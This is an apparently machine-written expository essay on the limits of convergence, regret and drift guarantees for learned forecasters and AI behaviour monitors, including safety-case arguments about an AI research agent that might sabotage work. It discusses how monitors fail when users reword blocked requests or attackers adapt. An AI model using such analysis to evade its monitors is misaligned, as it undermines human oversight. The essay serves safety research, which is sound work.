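# Do Convergence Guarantees Justify Trust in Learned Predictors and Monitors When the Data Change?

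## What does it mean to rely on a predictor because it converges?

A convergence guarantee is a theorem about what happens to a learning system as it sees more data. Some guarantees show that the system's errors become ever rarer, and others that its error rate settles at a value its designers chose beforehand, such as one miss in ten. Engineers and safety researchers cite these results as reasons to trust systems that forecast prices, monitor machinery or check an AI system's behavior. But many of the results assume that the source of the data stays the same, and in deployed systems it usually changes. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, describe change as normal for machine learning services, where a system that performs well at launch may degrade within weeks.

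A predictor is any learned system that outputs a forecast, a score or a set of likely outcomes. The most familiar kind is a forecaster. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, built one for the stock market that gives a range each trading day for how sharply a share price will move, and aims for the true value to fall inside that range on 90% of days. An anomaly detector learns from normal cases alone and flags whatever is unlike them. A bank might train one on a customer's ordinary card payments to flag unusual ones. A behaviour monitor reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer) and flags conduct it classifies as harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes monitors that use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations,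 to detect prompts asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Developers already depend on such tools. OpenAI says that monitoring has long been part of its model development and that it monitors, among other things, the coding agents it runs internally.

### What the data may do

A loss is a number that scores a single prediction, with higher values for worse predictions. The simplest loss for a monitor is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, so the total loss is the number of errors and the average loss is the error rate.

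The easiest theorems assume that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that each data point is drawn independently from the same distribution, like repeated rolls of one die. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires only that shuffling the data leaves their joint probability unchanged. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they aren't independent, since an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. Exchangeability alone is enough to calculate some useful probabilities. For example, if 99 past cases and one new case are exchangeable and no two are equally strange, the new case has a chance of exactly one in 100 of being the strangest, whatever distribution they came from.

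Data are stationary when the probability distribution of a stretch of data does not depend on when the stretch begins. The vibration of a well-kept engine may be stationary even though each minute resembles the one before and shuffling the minutes would destroy that resemblance. The distribution of nonstationary data changes over time, so such data cannot be i.i.d. or exchangeable.

Researchers first classify changes in the data by what changes. A change in the distribution of the inputs X, written P(X), is called covariate shift or virtual drift. A change in the relation of inputs to the outcome Y, written P(Y | X), is called real drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a standard review, uses "concept drift" for both and observes that they occur together in many applications. The Gemini probes, which were trained on short prompts and failed on long ones, are an example of a change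 in inputs. An example of real drift is an AI agent's command to empty a folder, which is harmless while the folder holds test files but harmful once it holds customer records, even though the text of the command is identical. A predictor's errors can therefore multiply while its inputs look ordinary. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detecting real drift typically requires labelled data, meaning cases for which somebody has supplied the true outcome.

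Changes also differ in speed. In the same framework, each drift has a starting point and an ending point. An abrupt drift starts and ends at the same point, as when a company replaces its AI agent with a new model overnight. In a gradual drift, the old and new conditions coexist while the new one becomes steadily more common, as when the company moves its customers to the new model one by one. In an incremental drift, a single condition keeps changing, as when the company adjusts the model slightly every day.

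There is some disagreement about whether recurring changes count as drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) counts the seasons as recurrent drift, whereas *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the word for unforeseeable change and treats hot summers as part of the pattern to be learned. The dispute is partly verbal, but it also has a practical side, because a predictor can learn the summer pattern if the date is one of its inputs, while without the date each summer is a shift in the data.

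Finally, the predictor may itself cause the change. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it predicts a default, and the rate then affects whether the applicant defaults. Traffic forecasts alter traffic in a similar way. In a later review, also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish self-fulfilling from self-negating predictions and point out that in machine learning both often appear as distribution shift. The usual response is to retrain, but each retrained model changes the data again once it is in use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats deliberate evasion as another example. If a monitor blocks a user's request, the user may reword it until it passes, and the monitor then receives requests that exist only because of its earlier decisions.

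### The argument from convergence

In its barest form, the case for relying on a converging predictor runs as follows:

1. A theorem guarantees that, under certain conditions, the predictor's errors vanish or its error rate reaches a target.
2. Those conditions hold where the predictor is in use.
3. Therefore its users may rely on it now.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the UK government's AI Security Institute, develops a similar argument in detail. The proposal concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The developers train the agent through debate, a game in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge rewards the winner. The safety argument needs four claims: training has brought the agent close to the best possible play; near-best play produces wrong answers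 in at most a small fraction of cases; further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a stated limit; and errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues' argument depends heavily on a claim that the bare argument lacks, about how much harm errors can add up to. They defend this claim by restricting the agent to a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions can do much harm before the system is retrained. They add that continued training is not an adequate safeguard where a few errors could cause great harm, and they do not think that anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. The underlying idea comes from Paul Christiano's essay *Low stakes alignment*. He writes that when the inputs change, the system may behave poorly for a while and then adapt, which is tolerable if each decision matters little. He also concedes that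 one can usually prove little of interest about neural networks.

Even if we grant both premises, the bare argument has a gap, because the premises are about a long run of predictions and the conclusion is about relying on the predictor today, possibly for a single prediction. The size of the gap depends on what the theorem bounds.

### A monitor of one million actions

Suppose a behaviour monitor classifies each of 1,000,000 actions by AI agents as harmless or harmful. The actions arrive at a steady 1,000 an hour, so the run takes about six weeks. This scale is realistic, since Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on a sample of 998,481 "tool calls", single actions such as running code or sending a message, that customers' agents had made through the company's Claude models. About 0.8% of them appeared irreversible, which would be about 8,000 in a million actions.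 The figure is approximate because Claude made the classifications and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

Suppose also that a theorem bounds the monitor's total errors after T actions by the square root of T. Bounds of this form are common in the theory of regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of a chosen comparator on the same data. The monitor then makes at most 1,000 errors over the first million actions, a rate of 0.1%, and at most 10,000 over the first 100 million, a rate of 0.01%. The monitor converges in the sense that its average error tends to zero.

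Yet all 1,000 errors may fall in one hour. The monitor could be right for 999 hours and then wrong about every action in the thousandth, letting each harmful one through and blocking each harmless one, without ever exceeding the cap. The cap allows a second such hour by action 4,000,000, a third by action 9,000,000, and so on without end, even though the average error still tends to zero. The cap also doesn't determine which errors the monitor makes. If 1,000 of the first million actions are harmful, a monitor that never flags anything misses all of them and still makes only the 1,000 errors the cap allows.

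*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) proves a general version of this example for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. An algorithm with the best achievable regret may still make infinitely many mistakes, including the worst possible ones. The paper illustrates this with drug treatment, where regret adds up the harm to patients, so a few severe complications can produce the same regret as many mild side effects.

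A predictor can therefore perform well on average over time without performing well at each time. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a guarantee for performance at each time, mainly in the bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs. The guarantee is that, with high probability, the shortfall of the learner's choice relative to the best option stays below a shrinking bound in every round t. No algorithm can make that bound shrink faster than about 1/√t in all cases. An algorithm that attains this rate also has near-optimal regret (total shortfall over all rounds), but an algorithm with near-optimal regret may not attain the rate. The paper shows that a well-known family of algorithms, which favour whichever option might still turn out best, cannot attain it,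 although some of them do very well by cumulative measures.

Applied to the monitor, such a guarantee would keep the chance of an error on action t below 1/√t. In the thousandth hour the monitor would then make about one error on average, whereas the cap on total errors allowed 1,000 in that hour. But the payoffs in these bandit problems come from fixed distributions. The proofs show that a learner can become reliable round by round when those distributions stay the same, and they do not cover a change in the thousandth hour.

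A promise of no serious error before some date is even more demanding. If a wrong verdict on any of the 8,000 irreversible actions counts as serious, and the monitor has an independent 0.1% chance of error on each, it will make eight serious errors on average and has about a one in 3,000 chance of making none. For a 99% chance of making none, its chance of error on each action would have to be about one in 800,000. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) builds this arithmetic into its objective by multiplying together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at every step. It compares the product with that of a trusted mentor and requires the total expected regret, not just its average, to go to zero as the number of steps grows.

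Avoiding serious errors doesn't guarantee a low average error either. A monitor that blocks every action lets no harm through, but it is almost always wrong because nearly all actions are harmless.

### How long is the long run?

Guarantees also differ in whether they apply at any particular time. An asymptotic guarantee describes only the limit as the number of predictions grows without end, so errors in any finite opening stretch don't affect it. (Buhl and colleagues use "asymptotic guarantee" more loosely, for an argument that high performance in training implies approximately good behaviour.) If a monitor is wrong about each of the first million actions it judges and right about every later one, its average error tends to zero, but its users would have received only wrong verdicts for six weeks.

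A finite-time guarantee gives a number for each T. The square-root cap is one, which is why it yields the figure of 1,000; its weakness is that it bounds a total. Gibbs and Candès prove a result that contains both forms. Their forecaster widens its ranges after a miss and narrows them after a success, and whatever the data do, its miss rate over the first T rounds differs from the target by at most

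(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ),

where α₁ is the initial setting of the target and γ is the size of each adjustment. As T grows this goes to zero, so the miss rate converges to the target. With the values they used on stock data, a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, the expression equals 181/T. After 250 trading days, about a year, it is 0.72, and the theorem permits a miss rate anywhere from zero to 82%. After 1,000 days the upper end is still 28%. Only after 10,000 days, some forty years of trading, does the bound come within two percentage points of the target. A predictor that makes 10,000 predictions a day would get there in a day.

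The forecaster did far better in practice than this worst case. On the four stocks that Gibbs and Candès present in detail, its success rate over two-year windows varied around 90% by no more than chance would explain, whereas a version without the adjustments failed badly on the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. They chose those four from twelve because the unadjusted version had clearly failed on them, but they report that the adjusted version did well on all twelve. These results are good evidence about those twelve stocks, but the theorem alone would not have guaranteed them over any period that matters to an investor.

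A finite-time bound can also cover just the recent past instead of the whole record. Lamaakal and colleagues bound the average loss over a sliding window of the latest predictions. Their bound holds at all time steps simultaneously with a chosen probability, so an operator can check it at any moment. For the monitor, the bad hour would appear as a 10% error rate in a window of 10,000 actions, but as only 1% in a window of 100,000, which an operator might well accept. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change, but somebody must establish the true verdict for a uniformly random sample of the actions in each window, and the bound cannot reflect the errors until those verdicts arrive.

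## What does a low-regret guarantee promise when the data can change in any way?

Regret bounds hold without any assumption about how the data arise. The data may be i.i.d., may drift, or may come from an opponent who picks each outcome to make the learner do as badly as possible, and the same bound applies. In their textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) treat the data as the product of an unknown mechanism that may even react to the forecaster. Without a probability distribution there is no expected error to bound, so they compare the learner with a set of reference predictors, which they call experts. An expert can be anything that makes predictions, such as a simple rule or a trained network.

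Suppose the company in the earlier example has 100 candidate monitors that each give a verdict on every action, and a learner combines their verdicts into one. The true verdict becomes known after each action. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert, the single monitor with the lowest total loss in hindsight. Regret is low if it grows more slowly than the number of actions T, so that the average excess loss per action tends to zero.

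### One perfect expert

In the easiest case, at least one expert never errs, but the learner doesn't know which. The halving algorithm follows the majority of the experts that have made no mistakes so far and discards every expert that errs. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts are wrong too, so after m mistakes at most N/2^m of the original N remain. A perfect expert is never discarded, so at least one expert always remains and m is at most log₂ N. With 100 experts, the learner makes at most six mistakes, however many actions it judges.

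This guarantee is far stronger than the square-root cap, and it limits the harm from a change in the data. But it assumes that one expert stays perfect through every change. If the best expert makes one mistake, the algorithm discards it permanently and may eventually have no experts left.

### Exponential weights

The remedy is to reduce an expert's influence after a mistake instead of removing it. The exponential-weights algorithm, which *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) traces to Vovk in 1990 and to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994, does this for any losses between 0 and 1:

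1. Give each of the N experts a weight of 1, and choose a learning rate η > 0.
2. In each round, divide every weight by the sum of the weights, so that each expert has a probability.
3. Predict with the average of the experts' predictions under these probabilities, or draw one expert at random and copy its prediction.
4. When the outcome arrives, multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × its loss).

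A monitor that must answer yes or no needs the random draw. Suppose one expert always answers "harmful" and another always answers "harmless". If the learner uses a fixed rule to compute its verdict from past data, an opponent who knows the rule can make every verdict wrong, while one of the two experts is right at least half the time. A random draw prevents this as long as the opponent cannot see it in advance. The learner's loss in a round is then its expected loss, which is the average of the experts' losses weighted by the probabilities in step 2.

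The proof of the regret bound is short, and *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) contains a version of it. Let W be the sum of the weights, which starts at N. Step 4 multiplies W by the average of exp(−η × loss) under the current probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, shows that this factor is at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the learner's loss in that round. If L is the learner's total loss, then after T rounds

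ln W ≤ ln N − ηL + η²T/8.

The sum of the weights is also at least as large as the best expert's weight alone, which is exp(−ηL*) if that expert's total loss is L*. Combining the two inequalities gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A large learning rate shrinks the first term and a small one shrinks the second. They are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound becomes

L − L* ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

With 100 experts and 1,000,000 actions, the learner makes at most about 1,517 more errors than the best expert, in expectation. The learning rate is about 0.006, so each wrong verdict reduces an expert's weight by about 0.6%. Setting this rate requires knowing T beforehand, but *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) shows that a learning rate that falls over time keeps the regret below √(T ln N) without knowing T. Under this bound, the monitor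 makes at most about 68 excess errors in the first hour (6.8% of its verdicts) and 2,146 in the first million actions (0.2%), in expectation.

No algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. *How to Use Expert Advice* (1995) shows that the smallest achievable excess is of the order of the square root of the number of mistakes the best expert makes. When that expert is very accurate, the excess is much smaller than √T.

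### The comparator must be good

The proof assumes nothing about where the losses come from. Hoeffding's lemma applies to any losses between 0 and 1, and the only probabilities in the argument are the ones the algorithm assigns. Consistency theorems, by contrast, restrict the random process that generates the data. The regret bound needs no such restriction because it guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as its best expert, however well or badly that expert does.

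Suppose that the best of the 100 monitors makes no errors on the first 900,000 actions. The company then moves its customers to a new AI agent, and every monitor is wrong about half of the remaining 100,000 actions. The best monitor finishes with 50,000 errors, and the bound allows the learner 51,517, an excess of about 0.15% of all actions. The guarantee holds even though the learner's verdicts may have been no better than chance for the last four days. If every monitor were wrong about every action, the learner would be too, and its regret would be zero.

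A low-regret guarantee therefore replaces an assumption about the data with the assumption that at least one expert will perform well on whatever data arrive. This is still an assumption about the future, and a good record before the shift doesn't establish it. Arguments for retraining AI systems that rest on low regret also depend on it, because a retrained system can do no better than the models available to training.

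Designers can make the condition more likely to hold by adding experts, and the cap on regret grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of their number. Going from 100 experts to 10,000 raises the cap only from 1,517 to 2,146. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi mention an interpretation in which each expert is the best forecaster for one possible state of nature, so that low regret makes the learner robust to not knowing which state obtains. A company could include monitors trained for many kinds of agent and many styles of attack. This would protect it against the changes its designers had thought of, provided that they had built a monitor that copes with each.

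### Experts that take turns

A single expert may also be a poor comparator because different experts are good at different times. Suppose one expert is right about the first 500,000 actions and wrong about the next 500,000, while a second expert does the reverse. Each makes 500,000 errors, so a learner that makes 500,000 errors has no regret. Exponential weights makes about that many. The first expert has such a large lead by the middle of the run that the second catches up only at the very end, so the learner follows the wrong expert for almost the whole second half. The learner's long memory helps while the data stay the same but slows its response when they change.

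*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) instead compares the learner with the best sequence of experts that switches from one expert to another S times. One way to get a bound is to treat every such sequence as an expert and apply exponential weights. The logarithm of the number of sequences then replaces ln N in the bound. There are about N × (N − 1)^S × C(T − 1, S) sequences, where C(T − 1, S) is the number of ways to place the switches.

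Running an algorithm with so many experts directly would be impractical, but Herbster and Warmuth's fixed-share algorithm achieves nearly the same bound with only one weight per expert. After each round, it takes a small fraction α of every expert's weight and shares the total equally among all of them. According to *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), α = 0 gives an ordinary Bayesian mixture, which corresponds to exponential weights without sharing, while α = 1 keeps the weights fixed. For values in between, no expert's share of the weight can fall much below α/N, so an expert with little weight can recover quickly. With α set to one in a million and a suitable learning rate, the second expert in the example overtakes the first about 1,350 actions after the change, instead of 500,000.

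The cap on excess errors rises with the number of switches. For 100 experts and a million actions, the counting argument gives a cap of about 9,300 excess errors with 10 switches and 79,000 with 1,000 switches. With 100,000 switches, one every ten actions on average, the cap is about 626,000, which is more than the 500,000 errors expected from tossing a coin for every verdict. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives a fixed-share bound of order √(T S log(NT)) for T actions, S switches and N experts. If S grows in proportion to T, the bound no longer implies that the average excess error approaches zero.

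The learner does not need to know the number of switches, S, or their dates in advance. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) obtains switching bounds without this information, using a method that runs several copies of a basic learner, started at different times. The number of active copies grows only with the logarithm of T.

Low regret is harder to guarantee when the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose, as may happen when a monitor blocks an action and nobody finds out what the action would have done. In this setting, data that react to the learner can force regret of order S√T, a result that *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (2026) credits to Marinov and Zimmert in 2021. The 2026 paper's algorithm achieves the lower order √((1 + S)T) without being given S, but in a problem where the learner's decisions may be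 arbitrarily large. The 2021 result applies to finite sets of options, which is closer to the case of a company choosing among 100 monitors.

### How much change is too much?

Counting switches suits abrupt drift but not data that change a little every day. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, use a more flexible measure of change. They take the largest amount by which the expected loss of any decision moves from one round to the next, add these amounts up, and limit the total to a variation budget V. A single jump of size 1 uses as much of the budget as a thousand steps of 0.001, and random fluctuation in individual outcomes uses none. They also use a stricter comparator, the best decision for each round, chosen with full knowledge of that round's loss function. The learner's excess loss over this comparator is its dynamic regret.

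Their method is to take an algorithm with low ordinary regret and restart it from scratch every Δ rounds. They prove that the dynamic regret is then at most

(number of blocks) × (ordinary regret over Δ rounds) + 2ΔV.

The first term is the regret from learning anew in every block, and the second is the loss from using one comparator for a whole block while the best decision changes. Shorter blocks reduce the second term but increase the first. Since ordinary regret over Δ rounds is of order √Δ, the best block length is of order (T/V)^(2/3), and the total is of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

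Suppose exponential weights runs with 100 experts for a million actions. For V = 1, the inequality gives its lowest cap on dynamic regret, about 31,000, when each block has about 5,200 actions. For V = 1,000, an average change of 0.001 per action, the best block length falls to 52 actions and the cap rises to about 314,000.

No algorithm can improve this order in general, and *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) sketches why for a closely related problem. An adversarial environment divides time into blocks of H rounds and starts a new problem in each, with good and bad decisions differing by only about 1/√H. A learner with noisy data needs about H rounds to tell them apart and loses about √H in the meantime, so it loses about T/√H over all T/H blocks. Each new problem uses up about 1/√H from the budget V, so the blocks can be as short as H = (T/V)^(2/3), and the total loss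 is again V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

If V = cT for some constant c, this expression equals c^(1/3)T. The average excess per round then stays on the order of c^(1/3), or 0.1 for c = 0.001, however long the learner runs. Besbes and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret proportional to T in this case. In the extreme case, a fresh coin toss before each action decides which of two monitors will be right. Past data don't help predict the next toss, so any learner errs half the time on average, while a comparator chosen with knowledge of the tosses never errs.

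So the guarantee is informative only if the total change grows more slowly than the number of rounds, though the change need not stop. Besbes and colleagues give the example of a loss function that never settles but changes by about 1/√t in round t, which makes V of order √T. The average excess then tends to zero at the rate T^(−1/6). Ignoring constants, it is 10% after a million rounds and reaches 1% only after a trillion.

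*On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) shows that a learner can attain the V^(1/3)T^(2/3) rate without V as an input. But people using the learner still need a value for V to turn the rate into a number of errors, and V depends on changes that have not happened yet.

Related work measures the total distance that the comparator's decisions move, called the path length P. The best possible order of regret is then √(T(1 + P)). *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2025) describes this result and derives better rates for losses with enough curvature. For general convex losses the same difficulty remains, because the bound is proportional to T when the path length is.

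### Guarantees for every interval

Like the square-root cap, these bounds don't restrict when the errors occur. Interval regret comes closer to a guarantee about each moment, because it requires the learner to compete with the best fixed comparator on every stretch of the data. This would rule out the monitor's bad hour of 1,000 straight errors, as long as some expert did well in that hour.

In some problems, even with curved losses, an algorithm can have optimal regret on every interval and still fail to achieve optimal dynamic regret, which is measured against changing comparators. *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (2026) shows this, refuting a conjecture it describes as widely held, that the first guarantee implies the second. The paper also repairs the failure by running an interval method on a larger set of decisions with a modified loss.

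Averages over a recent window can be even more misleading. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) studies sliding-window local regret, which is low when small adjustments to the learner's decision would not improve its recent average loss. The paper proves that this quantity can stay low while dynamic regret grows in proportion to T, even for convex losses. For example, if the target alternates between 1 and −1 and the loss is squared error, the best fixed forecast over any two consecutive rounds is 0. No small adjustment would lower the two-round average loss of a forecaster that always answers 0, but it loses 1 in every round, while a comparator that alternates with the target loses nothing.

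### When the data react to the learner

Regret has a natural meaning if the data would have been the same whatever the learner did, because the comparator's loss is then what the learner would have suffered in the comparator's place. The meaning is lost when earlier predictions influence later data. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, make the problem explicit by letting the loss in round t depend on the whole sequence of decisions x₁, …, x_t. Ordinary regret compares the learner's loss in that round with

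f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y),

the loss of switching to decision y in round t after the learner's actual history. But a comparator that had chosen y all along would have suffered

f_t(y, …, y).

Policy regret is the learner's total loss minus the total of these second quantities for the best y.

Policy regret can be close to its maximum even when ordinary regret is zero. Suppose a company chooses each day between a strict monitor and a lenient one. If it uses the lenient monitor on the first day, a group of attackers notices and from then on sends only requests that both monitors misjudge. If it starts with the strict one, the attackers leave for good, and both monitors are right about every later request. A company that starts with the lenient monitor has no ordinary regret, because the strict monitor would have failed just as often on the requests the company received. Its policy regret is nearly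 the whole length of the run, because starting with the strict monitor would have driven the attackers away.

Arora and colleagues prove that examples of this kind exist for every learner. For any learner, there is an environment with unlimited memory in which policy regret grows in proportion to T while ordinary regret is zero. The environment only has to penalize an opening move that the learner makes with positive probability. They add that a learner can achieve low regret by "cheating", which means repeating an action that makes every option do badly in the next round, so that the alternatives do no better than the learner.

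A learner can guarantee low policy regret if the environment reacts only to the last m decisions. The learner keeps each decision for a block of more than m rounds, then updates using the block's average loss. After the first m rounds of a block, the environment reacts as it would if the learner had always made the current decision. This turns an ordinary regret bound of order √T into a policy regret bound of order T^(2/3).

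The constants matter a lot. Arora and colleagues apply the method to EXP3, a version of exponential weights for learners that see only the loss of their own choice. With two options, a million rounds and a memory of five rounds, the leading term of their bound is about 128,000, compared with about 3,100 for ordinary regret. If the attackers remember the last 10,000 actions (ten hours), even the best block length gives a bound of about 900,000 errors in a million.

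Arora and colleagues left open whether better algorithms could achieve lower regret. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) reports an answer for a very mild kind of reaction, a fixed penalty whenever the learner changes its decision. Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres proved in 2014 that regret of order T^(2/3) is unavoidable in this case, up to logarithmic factors, and the 2026 paper lowers the upper bound to order (T/log T)^(2/3). Richer feedback allows lower regret, but the regret still grows with the number of past decisions that affect the loss. According to *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (2026), the best order against a fixed comparator is B√T when losses depend on the last B decisions. Once B is itself of order √T, which for the monitor means about an hour of actions, this bound is of order T and so guarantees nothing either.

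Other recent papers limit the environment in different ways. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory but requires the total effect of the learner's history on the losses to stay within order √T. That condition might hold for users who adjust their habits slightly, but hardly for attackers who switch methods as soon as one fails. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes that the opponent's response is a fixed function of the learner's last m policies. An attacker who acquires better tools during the run violates this assumption by responding to the same monitor differently at different times. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) allows both kinds of change at once and compares the learner with a sequence of models, each suited to the way the data respond at that time.

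These conditions are difficult to check from a monitor's records, which contain only the data that its own decisions produced. A trial on some of the users may not be enough to check them either. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study predictions that affect both a sample, such as an app's existing users, and the wider population of possible users. In the worst case, the sample behaves as the model predicts and the population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the sample when it is most wrong about the population.

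## How regular must the data be for learning to succeed?

Regret bounds hold for any data because they limit only how much worse the learner does than the best expert. To guarantee few errors in absolute terms, a theorem has to assume something about the process that produces the data.

The guarantees are strongest when the data are i.i.d. Suppose a fixed but unknown rule determines which actions are harmful, and the rule belongs to a known class of VC dimension d. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that rules in the class can classify in every possible combination. *Online Learning in Dynamically Changing Environments* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2023) cites a 1994 method whose chance of error on the next case is of order d/T after T cases. With d = 10 and a million past cases, that is about one in 100,000, ignoring constants. The bound holds at every T, so the expected total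 number of errors grows only like log T.

Learning from i.i.d. data is possible even if the rule can be any function. The nearest-neighbour method copies the verdict on the most similar past case, and its average error tends to zero for every rule, although this result gives no rate of convergence.

### Stationary data

A stationary process is ergodic if long-run averages are the same on every run. Repeated tosses of one biased coin are ergodic. If someone first draws a coin at random from a bag of differently biased coins and then tosses it repeatedly, the tosses are stationary but not ergodic, because the long-run share of heads depends on which coin they drew.

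In 1975 Thomas Cover asked whether one method could learn to forecast every stationary ergodic sequence of zeros and ones. Each forecast estimates the probability that the next symbol is a 1, given all the symbols so far, and the error is the distance between that estimate and the true probability. Bailey proved in 1976 that no method makes this error tend to zero with probability one for all such processes, and Ryabko reached the same result in 1988. Bailey never published his proof and Ryabko only sketched his, so Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz gave a short, complete proof in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* (1998).

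The counterexample is a machine that moves between numbered states. From state 0 it goes to state 1 and then to state 2. From state 2 and every later state, it either moves up by one or returns to state 0, with equal probability. It outputs 0 in states 0 and 1, and 1 in states 2, 4, 6 and so on. The outputs in states 3, 5, 7 and so on are chosen to defeat one particular predictor.

Suppose the machine starts in state 0 and has just reached state 2k for the first time. It will now either return to state 0, which outputs 0, or enter state 2k + 1. The true probability of a 1 is therefore 1/2 if state 2k + 1 outputs 1, and zero if it outputs 0. The predictor has no evidence about which it is, because the machine has never been in that state. If the predictor is more likely than not to forecast at least 1/4, the designer makes the state output 0, and otherwise 1. Either way, the forecast is off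 by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/2. Since the machine starts in state 0 with probability 1/4, this error has a probability of at least 1/8 at every new even state. There are infinitely many such states, so with probability at least 1/8 the predictor makes errors of this size infinitely often.

The designer fixes all the outputs before the run, so the process never changes. The predictor fails because the machine keeps reaching situations that the record does not contain. A behaviour monitor may face a similar problem when an AI agent carries a task one step further than any agent before it.

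But such moments become very rare. Starting from state 0, the machine takes 4^k − 2 steps on average to reach state 2k, so it reaches only about ten new even states in the first million steps. This rarity makes a weaker guarantee possible. Györfi and colleagues point out that some methods converge in probability, meaning that the chance of an error above any given size at time n tends to zero as n grows. Since no error here can exceed 1, the expected average error also tends to zero.

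Forecasting at every time becomes possible if the process has limited memory. In a Markov chain of finite order, the next symbol depends only on the last few symbols, and a predictor can estimate how many matter and then count frequencies. However, Bailey also proved that no test can determine, even in the limit, whether a stationary ergodic process is such a chain. Many standard methods succeed under "mixing" conditions, which limit how strongly the present depends on the distant past, but Györfi and colleagues complain that these conditions are also difficult to check.

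A predictor could instead abstain at difficult moments. *Limitations on intermittent forecasting* (Morvai and Weiss, 2005) describes an earlier method of Morvai's that forecasts only at times it selects. Its error at those times tends to zero for every stationary ergodic binary process, but the gaps between forecasts grow so quickly that the method is useless in practice. Morvai and Weiss prove that no method with this guarantee can also eventually forecast at every step whenever the process is a Markov chain of finite order.

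### Slow drift

Stationarity rules out lasting change. Another approach assumes that the distribution can change in every round, but only slightly, and uses a window of recent data for learning. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) describes the resulting trade-off in the window's length. A long window includes stale data that bias the estimate, while a short one has so little data that the estimate is noisy.

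Suppose a company estimates what share of its agents' actions is currently harmful from the true verdicts on the last r actions. Assume that the actions are independent and that the true share moves by at most Δ per action. The standard deviation of the estimate is at most 1/(2√r). The actions in the window are about r/2 rounds old on average, so drift shifts the estimate by at most about rΔ/2. The root-mean-square error is then at most about

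1/(2√r) + rΔ/2,

which is smallest at r = (2Δ)^(−2/3).

If Δ is one in a million, the true share can move by 0.1 percentage points an hour. The best window is then about 6,300 actions, or a little over six hours, and the error is at most about 0.9 percentage points. The error bound rises to 5.0 points with a window of 100 actions, nearly all of it from noise, and to 5.2 points with a window of 100,000 actions, nearly all of it from drift.

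At the best window, the bound equals 0.75 × (2Δ)^(1/3) however long the company has been collecting verdicts, so it does not tend to zero as data accumulate. The drift must be eight times slower to halve it. The same kind of balance set the best block length for learners with a variation budget.

A company rarely knows Δ. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives a method that adapts to the data without an estimate of the drift. Its error is almost as low as that of a method given the drift in advance, and it can do better than a method that relies on a loose bound for Δ. But no choice of window helps much just after an abrupt change, when nearly all the available data come from the old distribution.

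### Smooth data

Smoothness allows abrupt changes, and even an opponent who chooses the inputs, but it limits how precisely the opponent can target particular inputs. Suppose each action has a risk score between 0 and 1, and actions above an unknown cut-off are harmful. Without this limit, an opponent can always pick the score halfway between the highest one known to be harmless and the lowest one known to be harmful. The learner cannot tell whether this score is above the cut-off, so it may be wrong every time. The gap between the two known scores is about a millionth wide after 20 rounds, but the opponent can continue indefinitely.

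A process is σ-smooth if there is a reference distribution μ such that, whatever has happened before, the chance that the next input falls in a region A is at most μ(A)/σ. If μ is uniform and σ = 0.1, the chance that the next score falls in a gap covering one millionth of the range is at most one in 100,000. At σ = 1 the inputs are i.i.d., and as σ approaches zero the opponent can choose the inputs almost without restriction.

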